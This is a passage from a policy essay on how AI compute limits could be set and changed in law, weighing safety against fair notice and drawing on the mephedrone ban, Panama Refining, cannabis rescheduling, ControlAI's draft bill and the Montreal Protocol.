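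Quick decisions can also rest on bad evidence. Britain banned mephedrone in April 2010, 18 days after its drugs council recommended the ban, while newspapers were blaming the drug for the deaths of two teenagers. Tests later found that neither had taken it. The council had other reasons, so the ban may still have been right, but an AI accident would create similar pressure to act before anyone knew the cause.

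Frequent changes to the definition make it harder for people to know what is legal. Suppose a company starts a 100-day training run that will use 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and on day 60 the government lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³. The company has used 4.8 × 10²³ and will cross the new limit in two and a half days. The government could fairly order it to stop, but neither American nor European law would allow a court to punish the engineers for work that was legal when they did it.

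People also have to be able to find the current rule. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), one of the two cases in which the Supreme Court used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down a law, officials had been enforcing against oil producers a rule that an executive order had accidentally deleted. Neither the officials nor the producers noticed until the case was under way, because the government had no regular system for publishing its regulations. Congress created one, the Federal Register, later that year.

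### Tightening and loosening

A fixed compute limit becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects their agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but this rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, and the Director-General lowers the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If either the United States or China withholds approval, the limit returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days, and developers can build models that would previously have needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

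The agreement could reverse this default, so that an emergency reduction stayed in force until both countries voted to end it. A country whose companies were behind might then refuse to lift an unnecessary restriction because the restriction would hurt its rival more. The agreement could limit this problem by capping each emergency reduction at a factor of ten and ending it after a year unless the technical body published new evidence supporting the reduction.

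Rules that are hard to loosen can also outlast the reasons for them. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the most restrictive schedule of the UN's 1961 drug convention, partly because of its medical uses. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs did not agree until December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. An unnecessary restriction on AI could delay useful medical research for years. Whether that is worse than a dangerous model being built during a delay in tightening the rules depends on how likely and how harmful such a model would be.

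Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary can add a chip supplier to the register of regulated providers by sending it a notice, but needs the approval of both Houses to remove one. This extra barrier to loosening the rules hardly matters here. A company that had stopped supplying AI chips could stay on the register until Parliament found time to vote, but keeping it there would not prevent a superintelligence, and removing it by mistake would be easy to correct.

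For the limits that do matter, safety and fair notice can conflict. Suddenly lowering a limit may be the safest response to a new training method, but it makes legal work a crime, which raising one never does. A ban could address this by using orders first and long prison sentences later. Under ControlAI's draft, disobeying an emergency direction carries up to two years in prison. The government could send such a direction to a named developer on the day it discovered a danger, and Parliament could then decide whether to extend the offence that carries life imprisonment.

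A legislature could also write a falling limit into the law, just as the Montreal Protocol set dates for successive cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The limit might be 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year, 2 × 10²³ in the second and 3 × 10²² in the third. Developers would know each limit well in advance, and Congress would not have delegated the choice. Officials would still need an emergency power to lower the limit sooner in case training methods improved faster than the schedule assumed. If methods improved more slowly, the legislature could vote to postpone the next reduction, but if it could not agree, the limit would keep falling on schedule.
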